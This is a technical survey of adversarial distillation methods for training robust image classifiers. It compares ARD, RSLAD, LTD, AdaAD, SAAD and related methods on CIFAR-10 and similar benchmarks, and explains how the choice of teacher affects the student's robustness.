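| Gradient under the teacher's label (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. The ordinary label raises the cat logit strongly and lowers both others. The teacher's label raises the cat logit a fifth as much, leaves the dog logit unchanged and lowers the truck logit a little, since a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. With the teacher's label, the gradient reaches zero when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by $\ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ and the truck logit by $\ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$, whereas the ordinary label would keep widening these gaps.

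How much of the robustness comes from the soft labels and how much from the adversarial examples? Goldblum and colleagues ran all four combinations of a robust or ordinary teacher with clean or adversarial training images. These historical scores are for a MobileNetV2 student (a network designed for phones) with a ResNet-18 teacher, on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack:

| Teacher | Student trains on clean images | Student trains on adversarial examples |
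|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 44.61% |
| Adversarial training | 38.21% | 50.22% |

The same student reached 46.90% with adversarial training on ordinary labels and no teacher. So the adversarial examples account for most of the student's score, and a robust teacher adds about three points. With an ordinary teacher, the student did slightly worse than with no teacher.

### Low Temperature Distillation

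An ordinary teacher can still help if the student uses its labels only for clean images. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, started from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between a model's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. Their method, Low Temperature Distillation, minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(T^{\tau}(x), S(x)\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\big)$$

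LTD uses the teacher's soft label at temperature $\tau$ where TRADES uses the ordinary label. The weight $\lambda$ is about 6. Only the KL term pushes the student towards robustness, and it does not involve the teacher.

Chen and Lee keep the student at temperature 1 throughout, which avoids the inflated logits of defensive distillation. They also keep the teacher's temperature low, because a high temperature makes its labels nearly uniform and hides which classes resemble each other.

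In historical CIFAR-10 results, LTD's accuracy under AutoAttack falls sharply when $\tau$ is too high. TRADES alone had 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. LTD had 54.38% at $\tau = 1$, 55.09% at $\tau = 5$, 43.85% at $\tau = 12$ and 0% at $\tau = 15$. At $\tau = 15$, its clean accuracy was still 94.72%, and its robust accuracy during training had been almost 100%.

Some arithmetic suggests why. If a teacher's logit for the correct class is 12 higher than for each of nine other classes, its label at $\tau = 5$ assigns probability 0.55 to the correct class and 0.05 to each of the others. At $\tau = 15$ the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.09, almost exactly the heavy label smoothing that Fu and colleagues found to mask gradients. Once a student has learned such flat outputs, being fooled also adds very little to its loss. If a perturbation swaps the student's probabilities for the correct class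 and one wrong class, the KL term is 1.20 with the $\tau = 5$ label but only 0.09 with the $\tau = 15$ label.

Chen and Lee also tried an adversarially trained teacher, but the student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 82%, which they considered unacceptable. LTD is therefore best seen as an improvement to TRADES for someone who has no robust teacher. Models trained with LTD have since worked well as teachers.

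### Putting the soft label into the attack

ARD uses the ordinary label to craft its perturbations and the teacher's label to train on them. Robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), which Bojia Zi and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the teacher's label for both. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes it as ARD with the hard labels replaced. Its loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x) \,\|\, S(x)\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\big)$$

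with $\lambda = 5/6$ in the version that Melis and colleagues tested.

This changes what counts as a strong attack. Suppose the teacher's label is again (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). One perturbation moves the student to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which is a misclassification, and another moves it to (0.98, 0.015, 0.005), which is correct but far too confident. Cross-entropy with the ordinary label is much higher for the misclassification (1.61 against 0.02), but KL divergence from the teacher's label is higher for the overconfident answer (0.90 against 0.41). RSLAD can therefore spend some of its training on perturbations that don't cause misclassification.

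RSLAD's attack still seems worth using. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) compared six methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 student. They dropped RSLAD's clean term, so it differed from ARD only in the attack. With a teacher that suited all the methods, RSLAD reached 50.58% under AutoAttack and ARD 48.78%, but RSLAD's clean accuracy was 1.45 points lower. Goldblum and colleagues had tried a KL-based attack in 2019 and found that it lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. The two studies used different teachers, so the gain may not be general.

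### Deciding how far to trust the teacher

A robust teacher still gets some images wrong, and ARD copies its answers regardless. Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), by Jianing Zhu and colleagues, varies the student's trust from one sample to the next. In outline, the loss is

$$w(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\big) + \big(1-w(x)\big)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\big)$$

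The weight $w(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the teacher looks reliable on the perturbed image. When the weight is low, the student relies on its own output for the clean image instead, much as in TRADES. The attack is the same as ARD's.

Adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD), by Javier Maroto and colleagues, takes the simpler course of mixing the teacher's label with the ordinary one in fixed proportions:

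$$\mathrm{CE}\big((1-\lambda)\, y + \lambda\, T,\; S(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the teacher's soft label. In the cat example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the training label becomes (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The gradient becomes (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15), which is halfway between the two gradients in the table above.

Neither change made much difference in Lee and Chung's comparison. IAD scored 48.67% under AutoAttack and AKD 49.03%, both within about a quarter of a point of ARD. One likely reason is that teachers are rarely wrong on the adversarial examples used to train the student. Lee and Chung tested two recent teachers on examples that a student had produced from its training images, and the teachers classified about 99% of them correctly.

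### Letting the teacher respond to the perturbation

In all the methods so far, the attack looks only at the student's response to the perturbation. AdaAD, by Bo Huang and colleagues (2023), shows the perturbed image to both networks and searches for the perturbation on which they disagree most:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\big) \right]$$

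The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs throughout the neighbourhood of an image, instead of learning to give the same answer everywhere in it. This raised AutoAttack accuracy to 52.43%. However, if a perturbation fools both networks in the same way, their outputs match, so the loss is close to zero and training does not correct the error. An attacker who can download the teacher could use it as a surrogate to look for these shared errors.

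IGDM (indirect gradient distillation module) adds a term to another method, usually AdaAD. If two networks have matching gradients, they respond alike to small perturbations in any direction, but matching gradients directly would require second derivatives. IGDM compares outputs on opposite sides of the image instead. For a small perturbation, a network's logits $z$ satisfy

$$z(x+\delta) - z(x-\delta) \approx 2\,\nabla z(x)\cdot\delta$$

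so the difference measures the slope along $\delta$ without anyone computing a gradient of a gradient. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{AdaAD}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\Delta_T \,\|\, \Delta_S\big), \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x+\delta) - z(x-\delta)\big)$$

with one $\Delta$ for the teacher and one for the student. (The softmax is needed because raw differences can be negative, and KL divergence compares probabilities.) Lee and Chung set $\alpha$ to 1 on CIFAR-10 and to 20 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the term added only 0.12 points under AutoAttack with the teacher used for the scores above. On CIFAR-100, with another teacher, it added 1.66.

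### Using the steps along the way

PGD produces a new image at every step, and the usual methods discard all but the last. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, in *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples* (2024), keep them, on the grounds that the path towards the decision boundary carries information about where the boundary runs. Their method, DARWIN, starts from a loss that matches teacher and student on clean images and on fully perturbed ones. To this it adds the intermediate images $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(n-1)}$:

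$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x^{(i)}) \,\|\, S(x^{(i)})\big), \qquad w_i = (1-\gamma)\frac{i}{n} + \gamma\, \frac{\text{gap}_i}{\text{largest gap in the batch}}$$

The gap is the difference between the teacher's probability for the correct class on the clean image and the student's probability for that class on the intermediate image. Later steps and larger gaps get more weight. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an image from step 5 of 10 whose gap is half the largest in the batch gets a weight of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

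DARWIN also uses a targeted attack to push an image from another class towards the original image's class. An extra loss pulls the student's output on each perturbed image towards the teacher's output for the clean version and away from the teacher's output for the image from the other class.

In historical CIFAR-10 scores with a WideResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, DARWIN reached 84.48% clean accuracy and 52.24% under AutoAttack, close to the teacher's 84.92% and 52.55%. RSLAD reached 83.12% and 51.19%. On their own, the intermediate images raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.66% to 51.70% but slightly lowered clean accuracy, whereas the targeted branch raised clean accuracy from 83.09% to 84.68%. RSLAD did as well as DARWIN or better against stronger attacks, with limits of 12/255 and above, which include the 16/255 that Wang and colleagues allow in their transfer benchmark.

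### What the extra robustness costs

Lee and Chung also measured training speed and memory on a single NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. The table converts their speeds into hours for the 200 passes over the data that each student needed. The accuracies are for the ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 and an LTD-trained teacher:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time | Memory |
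|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 85.57% | 48.78% | 11 hours | 4.7 GB |
| AKD | 84.51% | 49.03% | 11 hours | 4.7 GB |
| IAD | 84.64% | 48.67% | 18 hours | 4.7 GB |
| RSLAD | 84.12% | 50.58% | 18 hours | 4.7 GB |
| AdaAD | 85.10% | 52.43% | 163 hours | 26.8 GB |
| IGDM with AdaAD | 85.31% | 52.55% | 171 hours | 26.8 GB |

AdaAD and IGDM are slow because every attack step sends a gradient back through the large teacher. Lee and Chung made this nearly four times faster by treating the teacher's response as linear near each image, so that one backward pass is enough. RSLAD looks like the sensible default for most builders, since AdaAD takes about nine times as long and gains less than two points.

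The gain over training without a teacher depends on which paper's baseline is used. In Lee and Chung's tests, TRADES scored 46.46%, and every method in the table beat it. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, report 49.75% for TRADES with a similar student, with ARD only half a point higher and RSLAD 1.7 points higher. A badly matched teacher can eliminate the gain. With two other highly robust teachers, all six methods scored between 40.6% and 44.9%, below TRADES. None of these scores involves an attack crafted on a surrogate, so they measure resistance to transfer only indirectly.

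### Skipping or shortening the attack

Crafting perturbations takes up most of the training time. Distilling a robust teacher on clean images alone avoids this step, and in Goldblum and colleagues' tests it took 5.13 hours, against 41.06 for ARD. The student can inherit some robustness this way, as the historical 38.21% in the earlier table shows, but the amount varies widely with the teacher, the dataset and the loss. The same student reached only 5.46% robust accuracy with a larger adversarially trained teacher, and 1.30% on CIFAR-100. Giving the ordinary label just 5% of the weight in the loss cut the 38.21% to 9.65%.

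More recent evidence is worse for distillation on clean images alone. Melis and colleagues distilled a robust teacher into students of the same architecture on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the teacher had 42.48% accuracy, the student trained only on clean images had 0.52%, and the one trained on adversarial examples had 41.64%. Two networks can give the same outputs on every clean image but different outputs on slightly perturbed copies, so clean-only distillation is not a reliable way to make a student robust.

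Shortening the attack is safer. In older tests of ARD, cutting it from ten steps to four lowered accuracy under PGD from 50.42% to 46.49% and raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.28%. Goldblum and colleagues' Fast-ARD reduces training time further by replaying each batch several times and using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the student's weights. Training took 5.15 hours, about the same as clean-only distillation, and the student reached 37.07% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.13% for a comparable fast method without a teacher. If ARD is too slow, a builder should probably reduce the number of attack steps first.

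### Two teachers

Robust teachers are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, and the student inherits this. Multi-teacher methods add an ordinary, "clean" teacher. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), MTARD uses the two teachers to improve accuracy and robustness together. Its successor, B-MTARD, has the loss

$$w_{\text{nat}}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(T_{\text{clean}}(x), S(x)\big) + w_{\text{adv}}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(T_{\text{robust}}(x+\delta), S(x+\delta)\big)$$

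The weights change during training so that the student learns from both teachers at a similar speed. The teachers' temperatures change too. If a teacher's output is sharper than the student's, that teacher's temperature goes up by 0.001, so that an overconfident teacher does not dominate.

In Takahashi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, B-MTARD had by far the best clean accuracy, at 89.52%, but only 45.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. RSLAD had 83.40% clean accuracy and 51.49% under AutoAttack. Compared with RSLAD, B-MTARD trades robustness for clean accuracy, so it is a poor choice when attacks are the main concern.

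Takahashi and colleagues' own method tries to get the clean accuracy at a lower price. It builds on information bottleneck distillation (IBD), which aims for internal features that keep what is relevant to the label and discard the rest of the image. IBD approximates this by pulling the student's features towards those of a robust teacher. Joint Distillation, the fuller of their two versions, does so with both teachers:

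$$(1-\alpha)\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(T_{\text{clean}}(x), S(x)\big) + \beta D_{\text{clean}}(x)\Big] + \alpha\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(T_{\text{robust}}(x+\delta), S(x+\delta)\big) + \beta D_{\text{robust}}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

$D$ is the squared distance between the student's features and the teacher's, summed with learned weights over pairs of layers. Setting $\alpha = 0.9$ gives most of the weight to the perturbed images. The simpler version, Double Distillation, takes soft labels from both teachers but features only from the robust one.

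On CIFAR-10, Joint Distillation had 84.02% clean accuracy and 51.89% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.62% and 51.78% for IBD in its best configuration. On CIFAR-100, Joint Distillation was 1.17 points higher than IBD in clean accuracy and 0.25 points lower under AutoAttack. These differences are small, given that Lee and Chung's students varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points between random seeds. Takahashi and colleagues summarise the balance with the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is 64.16 for Joint Distillation on CIFAR-10. Their table lists 62.91 for RSLAD, but this repeats ARD's figure. RSLAD's accuracies give 63.67, so Joint Distillation leads it by about half a point.

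Adding the second teacher raised training time by about half, from IBD's 260 minutes on an NVIDIA H100. It also suits larger students better. A Joint Distillation student with only one million parameters scored 0.74 points below IBD under AutoAttack. When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's balancing, clean accuracy rose to 86.77% but AutoAttack accuracy dropped to 47.14%. A clean teacher is worth adding if clean accuracy matters and the student has enough capacity, but it does not remove the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

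### Distillation for certified robustness

Every score so far depends on how good the attack was. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by measuring the share of images for which a program called a verifier proves that no perturbation within the limit can change the label. Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that are very hard to verify. For the robust teachers in Melis and colleagues' experiments, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds.

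Their method, AD-CERT, combines adversarial distillation with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP replaces each pixel value with the range that an attacker could reach and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. A neuron that computes $2a - b$, with $a$ and $b$ both between 0.4 and 0.6, gets the range 0.2 to 0.8. At the output, IBP compares the lowest possible logit of the correct class with the highest possible logits of the others, and this gives a loss at least as large as any real attack could cause. The estimate is pessimistic, because it combines extremes that may never occur together. PGD errs in the other direction, since it may miss the worst perturbation. AD-CERT mixes the two:

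$$(1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

AD-CERT's distillation term is the same as ARD's with $\alpha = 1$ and a temperature of 1. Earlier certified methods used cross-entropy with the ordinary label instead. Lowering AD-CERT's own $\alpha$ raises clean accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy at first, but then the network suddenly becomes impossible to verify.

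On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.08% of test images with a clean accuracy of 79.21%. The best earlier certified result for a network of the same general type was 64.60%. At 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.84%, while SortNet, which has a specialised architecture, reached 40.39%. Melis and colleagues also replaced the distillation term with RSLAD's loss, and the resulting network certified slightly fewer images. A rival method that distils features instead of probabilities certified 5.4 points fewer than AD-CERT at 2/255.

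The guarantee at 8/255 comes with much lower clean accuracy. The student's was 53.69%, almost 20 points below its teacher's. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%, less than a point above the certified figure, so masked gradients could have inflated the score by less than a point. For the images it covers, the proof also holds against transfer attacks from any surrogate, provided the perturbation stays within the limit.

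## Choosing the teacher and checking its soft labels

Choosing the most robust teacher available often produces a less robust student. Lee and Chung distilled 15 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench into the same student architecture, ResNet-18. Under RSLAD, a teacher with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced a student with 52.21%. The first student did worse than one trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 46.46%. Across the teachers, AutoAttack accuracy had a correlation of about −0.3 with the students' robust accuracy, averaged over six distillation methods.

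### Robust saturation

The older explanation is a gap in capacity between teacher and student. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used RSLAD to distil six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to a WideResNet-34-10, about 4.5 times the student's size, and fell with the two larger teachers. They called this robust saturation and suggested that a very large teacher is too complex for a small student to learn from.

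The fall could come from the training recipe rather than the teacher's size, though, because their experiment changed both. They used TRADES for the four smaller teachers but took the two largest from another research group, which had its own recipe.

Teacher size alone can't explain the differences in student robustness that Lee and Chung report. Four of their teachers are WideResNet-28-10 networks with 36.5 million parameters each, yet their students averaged 48.50%, 48.10%, 42.05% and 41.81% under AutoAttack. Another teacher was a ResNet-18, the same architecture as its students, so there was no capacity gap, but those students averaged only 45.37%. Students of a teacher with 24 times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 averaged 50.20%. The student's capacity does matter, but in a different way.

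### Confident soft labels and robust overfitting

Lee and Chung compared two teachers that worked well with two that worked badly. The bad ones gave much more confident soft labels on adversarial examples crafted against the student. Entropy measures this confidence:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of a label is 0 for an ordinary one-hot label and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ when ten classes are equally likely. The label (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.90, and (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) has an entropy of 0.11.

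Students of the confident teachers also showed robust overfitting. Late in training, their robust accuracy kept rising on training images but fell on test images. The decline began soon after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of 200.

The confident labels were mostly correct, so it isn't obvious why they should hurt. Lee and Chung's first answer involves what they call transferable adversarial samples. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that an attack on the student finds for image $x$, and $\delta_T$ the one that an attack on the teacher finds. The sample is transferable if

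$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S) \,\|\, T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S) \,\|\, T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

A sample is transferable if the student's perturbation moves the teacher's output closer to its output under the teacher's own attack than to its output on the clean image. Suppose the teacher outputs (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for a clean cat picture and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) under its own attack. If the student's perturbation changes the output to (0.65, 0.27, 0.08), the divergence is 0.23 from the clean output and 0.05 from the attacked output, so the sample is transferable. If the output only moves to (0.88, 0.09, 0.03), the divergences are 0.003 and 0.33, so the sample is not transferable.

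The teacher still predicts "cat" in all of these cases. "Transferability" here is a training diagnostic that compares a student with its own teacher on training images. It does not measure whether adversarial examples from an attacker's surrogate will fool the finished student. If anything, a teacher that is affected by the same perturbations as the student might make a good surrogate for attacking it. Lee and Chung did not test this, since their black-box tests used only query attacks.

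### Adversarial variance

To link confident labels to overfitting, Lee and Chung measured how much a student's answers under attack depend on which training images it happened to see. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves, distilled a student on each half, and attacked both students on the same test image. If $\hat{y}$ is a student's output under attack and $\bar{y}$ is the geometric mean of the students' outputs, rescaled to sum to 1, the expected loss splits into three parts:

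$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y})\big] = \underbrace{H(y)}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, \bar{y})}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar{y} \,\|\, \hat{y})\big]}_{\text{adversarial variance}}$$

If two students output (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) on a two-class problem, their mean output is (0.5, 0.5) and the variance is 0.087. If their outputs are identical, the variance is zero, even if both are wrong.

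The four teachers differ sharply on all of these measures. The table names each one after the lead author of the paper that released it, and the drop is the fall in accuracy under 20-step PGD from the student's best checkpoint to its last:

| Teacher | Teacher AutoAttack | Student AutoAttack | Drop | Adversarial variance | Transferable samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 0.006 | 98.1% |
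| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 0.027 | 67.7% |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 0.083 | 19.9% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 0.306 | 14.9% |

Across all 15 teachers, the share of transferable samples correlates strongly with the students' average AutoAttack accuracy (about 0.94), but this does not establish causation.

Lee and Chung got better evidence about cause by keeping the Rebuffi teacher and mixing the ordinary label into its soft labels in growing proportions. Mixing leaves the ratios between the wrong classes unchanged, so it alters little besides the teacher's confidence. Adversarial variance rose steadily with the share of the ordinary label, and higher variance went with more overfitting. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*,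 had found a related trade-off under RSLAD, where ordinary labels raised the student's clean accuracy and the teacher's labels raised its robustness. They recommended a roughly even mixture, but a builder who cares mainly about resisting attacks should probably use less of the ordinary label.

### Weighting samples by the teacher's entropy

Lee and Chung tested whether the samples that do not transfer can be discarded. Using the Bartoldson teacher, they trained on the full training set for 90 epochs, then continued with either the full set or part of it. The full set gave the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 44.42%. Continuing with only the 4,839 transferable images gave 44.00%, while continuing with only the other 45,161, about nine tenths of the data, gave 43.05%.

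Their method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), therefore keeps every image and changes its weight:

$$L_{\text{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(T(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\, L_{\text{AD}}(x_i, \delta_i)$$

$L_{\text{AD}}$ is the loss of another distillation method, by default AdaAD with the IGDM term. An image with the soft label (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gets about eight times the weight of one with (0.98, 0.015, 0.005). Computing the weight requires no extra run of the teacher, because training already runs it on the perturbed image. Testing for transferability directly would require a separate attack on the teacher.

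Entropy is only a rough stand-in for transferability. Lee and Chung prove that the left side of the transferability condition minus the right side is at least $H(T(x+\delta_S)) + \ln m$, where $m$ is the teacher's smallest class probability under its own attack. They concede that this bound can be useless for overconfident teachers. With $C$ classes, the entropy is at most $\ln C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so the bound never exceeds zero and can show that a sample is transferable only in the trivial case of uniform outputs. The justification for the weights is empirical. With the Gowal teacher, a transferable sample had higher entropy than a non-transferable one in 77% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

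SAAD-C, a variant, adds a loss on clean images that is larger where the teacher is confident:

$$L_{\text{SAAD-C}} = L_{\text{SAAD}} + \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(1 - \frac{H(T(x_i+\delta_i))}{\ln C}\right) \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_i) \,\|\, S(x_i)\big)$$

The idea is that a confident label contains little information about attacks but is still useful for ordinary accuracy. These are AutoAttack accuracies averaged over three random seeds. The students are ResNet-18s, or a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

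| Dataset and teacher | TRADES | RSLAD | IGDM with AdaAD | SAAD-C | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | 46.46% | 44.42% | 44.94% | 50.14% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal | 46.46% | 40.57% | 44.76% | 49.72% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang | 22.32% | 22.66% | 24.81% | 27.21% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Wang | 13.33% | 21.42% | 22.52% | 22.69% | 23.42% |

The table overstates what the weights contribute, because SAAD also averages the student's parameters over the later epochs and the older methods don't. When Lee and Chung gave IGDM the same averaging with the Gowal teacher, it rose from 44.76% to 48.18%, which cuts SAAD's lead from 5.6 points to 2.2. On Tiny-ImageNet the lead is under a point. Lee and Chung classify that teacher as ineffective too, yet every distillation method they tried with it beat TRADES by more than four points.

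SAAD-C needs careful tuning. With the Gowal teacher, raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.3 increased clean accuracy from 86.39% to 88.13% but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.72% to 42.65%.

Choosing a better teacher helps more than repairing a bad one. Plain RSLAD with the Chen teacher reached 52.21%, higher than SAAD with either difficult CIFAR-10 teacher. With a larger teacher from the Chen group, SAAD was only 0.14 points ahead of IGDM. SAAD is most useful when the teacher is fixed in advance or when nobody knows how well the teacher will work.

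### Images the student cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, call the shortage of transferable samples a symptom and look for the cause in the training data. They suspect that a given student cannot learn to classify some images robustly, however it is trained.

To find these images, they trained 60 networks of the same architecture, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers in the first table. They took each network at the epoch of its highest robust test accuracy, before overfitting set in, and attacked it with 10-step PGD on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An image is "robustly unlearnable" if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and "learnable" if all 60 classify it correctly under attack.

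The unlearnable set shrinks as the network grows. It contains 8,979 images for MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. It also grows with the perturbation limit. For ResNet-18 it has 38 images at 2/255, 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. So these images are too hard for a particular architecture at a particular limit, rather than simply mislabelled or corrupt, and a larger teacher may classify them robustly and with confidence.

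### The two-layer model

Lee and Chung analyse this mismatch in a simplified model with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has several patches, one containing a signal and the rest containing random noise. The signal is $\alpha y\mathbf{u}$ for a learnable sample and $\alpha y\mathbf{v}$ for an unlearnable one. The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, so it cannot use the signal in unlearnable samples. Both teachers are confident on learnable samples. On unlearnable samples, the "good" teacher ignores $\mathbf{v}$ and gives each class a probability of ½, while the "bad" teacher uses $\mathbf{v}$ and is confident. The "bad" teacher is the more capable model, and is called bad only because of its effect on this student.

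The gradient shows what goes wrong. If $f$ is the student's output on the perturbed sample, $f_T$ is the teacher's output on the clean one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to $yf$ is

$$\sigma(yf) - \sigma(yf_T)$$

On an unlearnable sample the student starts with $f$ near 0, so $\sigma(yf)$ is about 0.5. The good teacher's value is also 0.5, so the gradient vanishes and the student doesn't learn from the sample. The bad teacher's value is close to 1, so the gradient is about −0.5, almost the same as with an ordinary label. Training keeps pushing the student towards the right answer, but only its noise distinguishes this sample, so the student memorises the noise. An attacker can then add a similar pattern to a new image to overpower the real signal.

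Lee and Chung prove that the student learns $\mathbf{u}$ with either teacher. With the good teacher, its robust error on new learnable samples approaches zero, at least for a training time long enough for memorisation to occur with the bad teacher. With the bad teacher, the error is at least about one half. Adversarial training without a teacher also fails in this way if the data contain a few unlearnable samples, but succeeds if they contain none.

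These results hold with high probability under strict assumptions. The input dimension $d$ must exceed roughly the square of the number of samples, the number of unlearnable samples can be at most of the order of $\ln d$, and the attack during training may change only the signal patch. CIFAR-10 is far outside this range. Its images have 3,072 values, which would allow only around eight unlearnable samples, but 5,217 are unlearnable for ResNet-18. The theorems therefore explain a mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect in a real network. Lee and Chung's simulation is somewhat reassuring because it showed the same contrast between the two teachers with 200 samples in 100 dimensions, which is also outside the proven range.

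### Tests on real images

The mechanism also appears to operate in real networks. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones. As the share grew, a ResNet-18 student overfitted more under both PGD adversarial training and distillation from the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, the student's robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. Its robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, which is consistent with it not fitting the unlearnable images.

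Lee and Chung also tested PGD adversarial training without a teacher. When they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, the network still fitted nearly all of them, and its robust test accuracy changed over training just as it had with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test accuracy fell severely. Evidently, learning the correct labels of the unlearnable images did almost nothing to help the network resist attacks.

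Varying the perturbation limit gives more direct evidence of a link between the unlearnable set and the effect of teacher choice. At 2/255, where the set almost disappears, the four teachers' students had robust accuracies between 79.46% and 81.42%. At 8/255, their accuracies ranged from 41.85% with the Gowal teacher to 55.47% with the Chen teacher, in the order of the teachers' entropy on the unlearnable images. The choice of teacher therefore matters less when defending against very small perturbations.

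Lee and Chung compared a low-entropy teacher with a high-entropy one across five distillation methods. Students of the low-entropy teacher averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.59% for students of the high-entropy teacher. Their PGD accuracy also fell further from its peak by the end of training, by an average of 7.23 points compared with 0.53. Changing the method but keeping the same teacher moved AutoAttack accuracy by at most 5.5 points. Keeping the best checkpoint removes only part of the low-entropy teacher's disadvantage, because its students' PGD accuracy peaked at an average of 49.7%, compared with 55.5% for the high-entropy teacher's students.

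### A selection procedure

The first step is to shortlist teachers whose AutoAttack accuracy exceeds what the student can reach alone. Among these, a higher score is not a reason to prefer one teacher over another. A builder who trains the teacher should save the checkpoint with the highest robust validation accuracy. In Lee and Chung's self-distillation test, a teacher from its peak epoch reduced overfitting in the student, while its final checkpoint increased it. Maroto and colleagues likewise found that student robustness under RSLAD peaked when they stopped training the teacher partway through.

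**The builder can measure the teacher's entropy on attacks made against the student.** Finding the unlearnable set with 60 networks would take too much compute, but one network is enough to estimate it. The builder trains the student architecture with PGD adversarial training or TRADES, then attacks the best checkpoint with 10-step PGD on the training images. The images this checkpoint misclassifies form the estimated set. The builder then runs each candidate teacher on these perturbed images and averages the entropy of its outputs. In Lee and Chung's tests on 19 CIFAR-10 teachers, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The two good teachers in the first table had average entropies of 1.91 and 1.58, and the two bad ones had 0.87 and 0.20.

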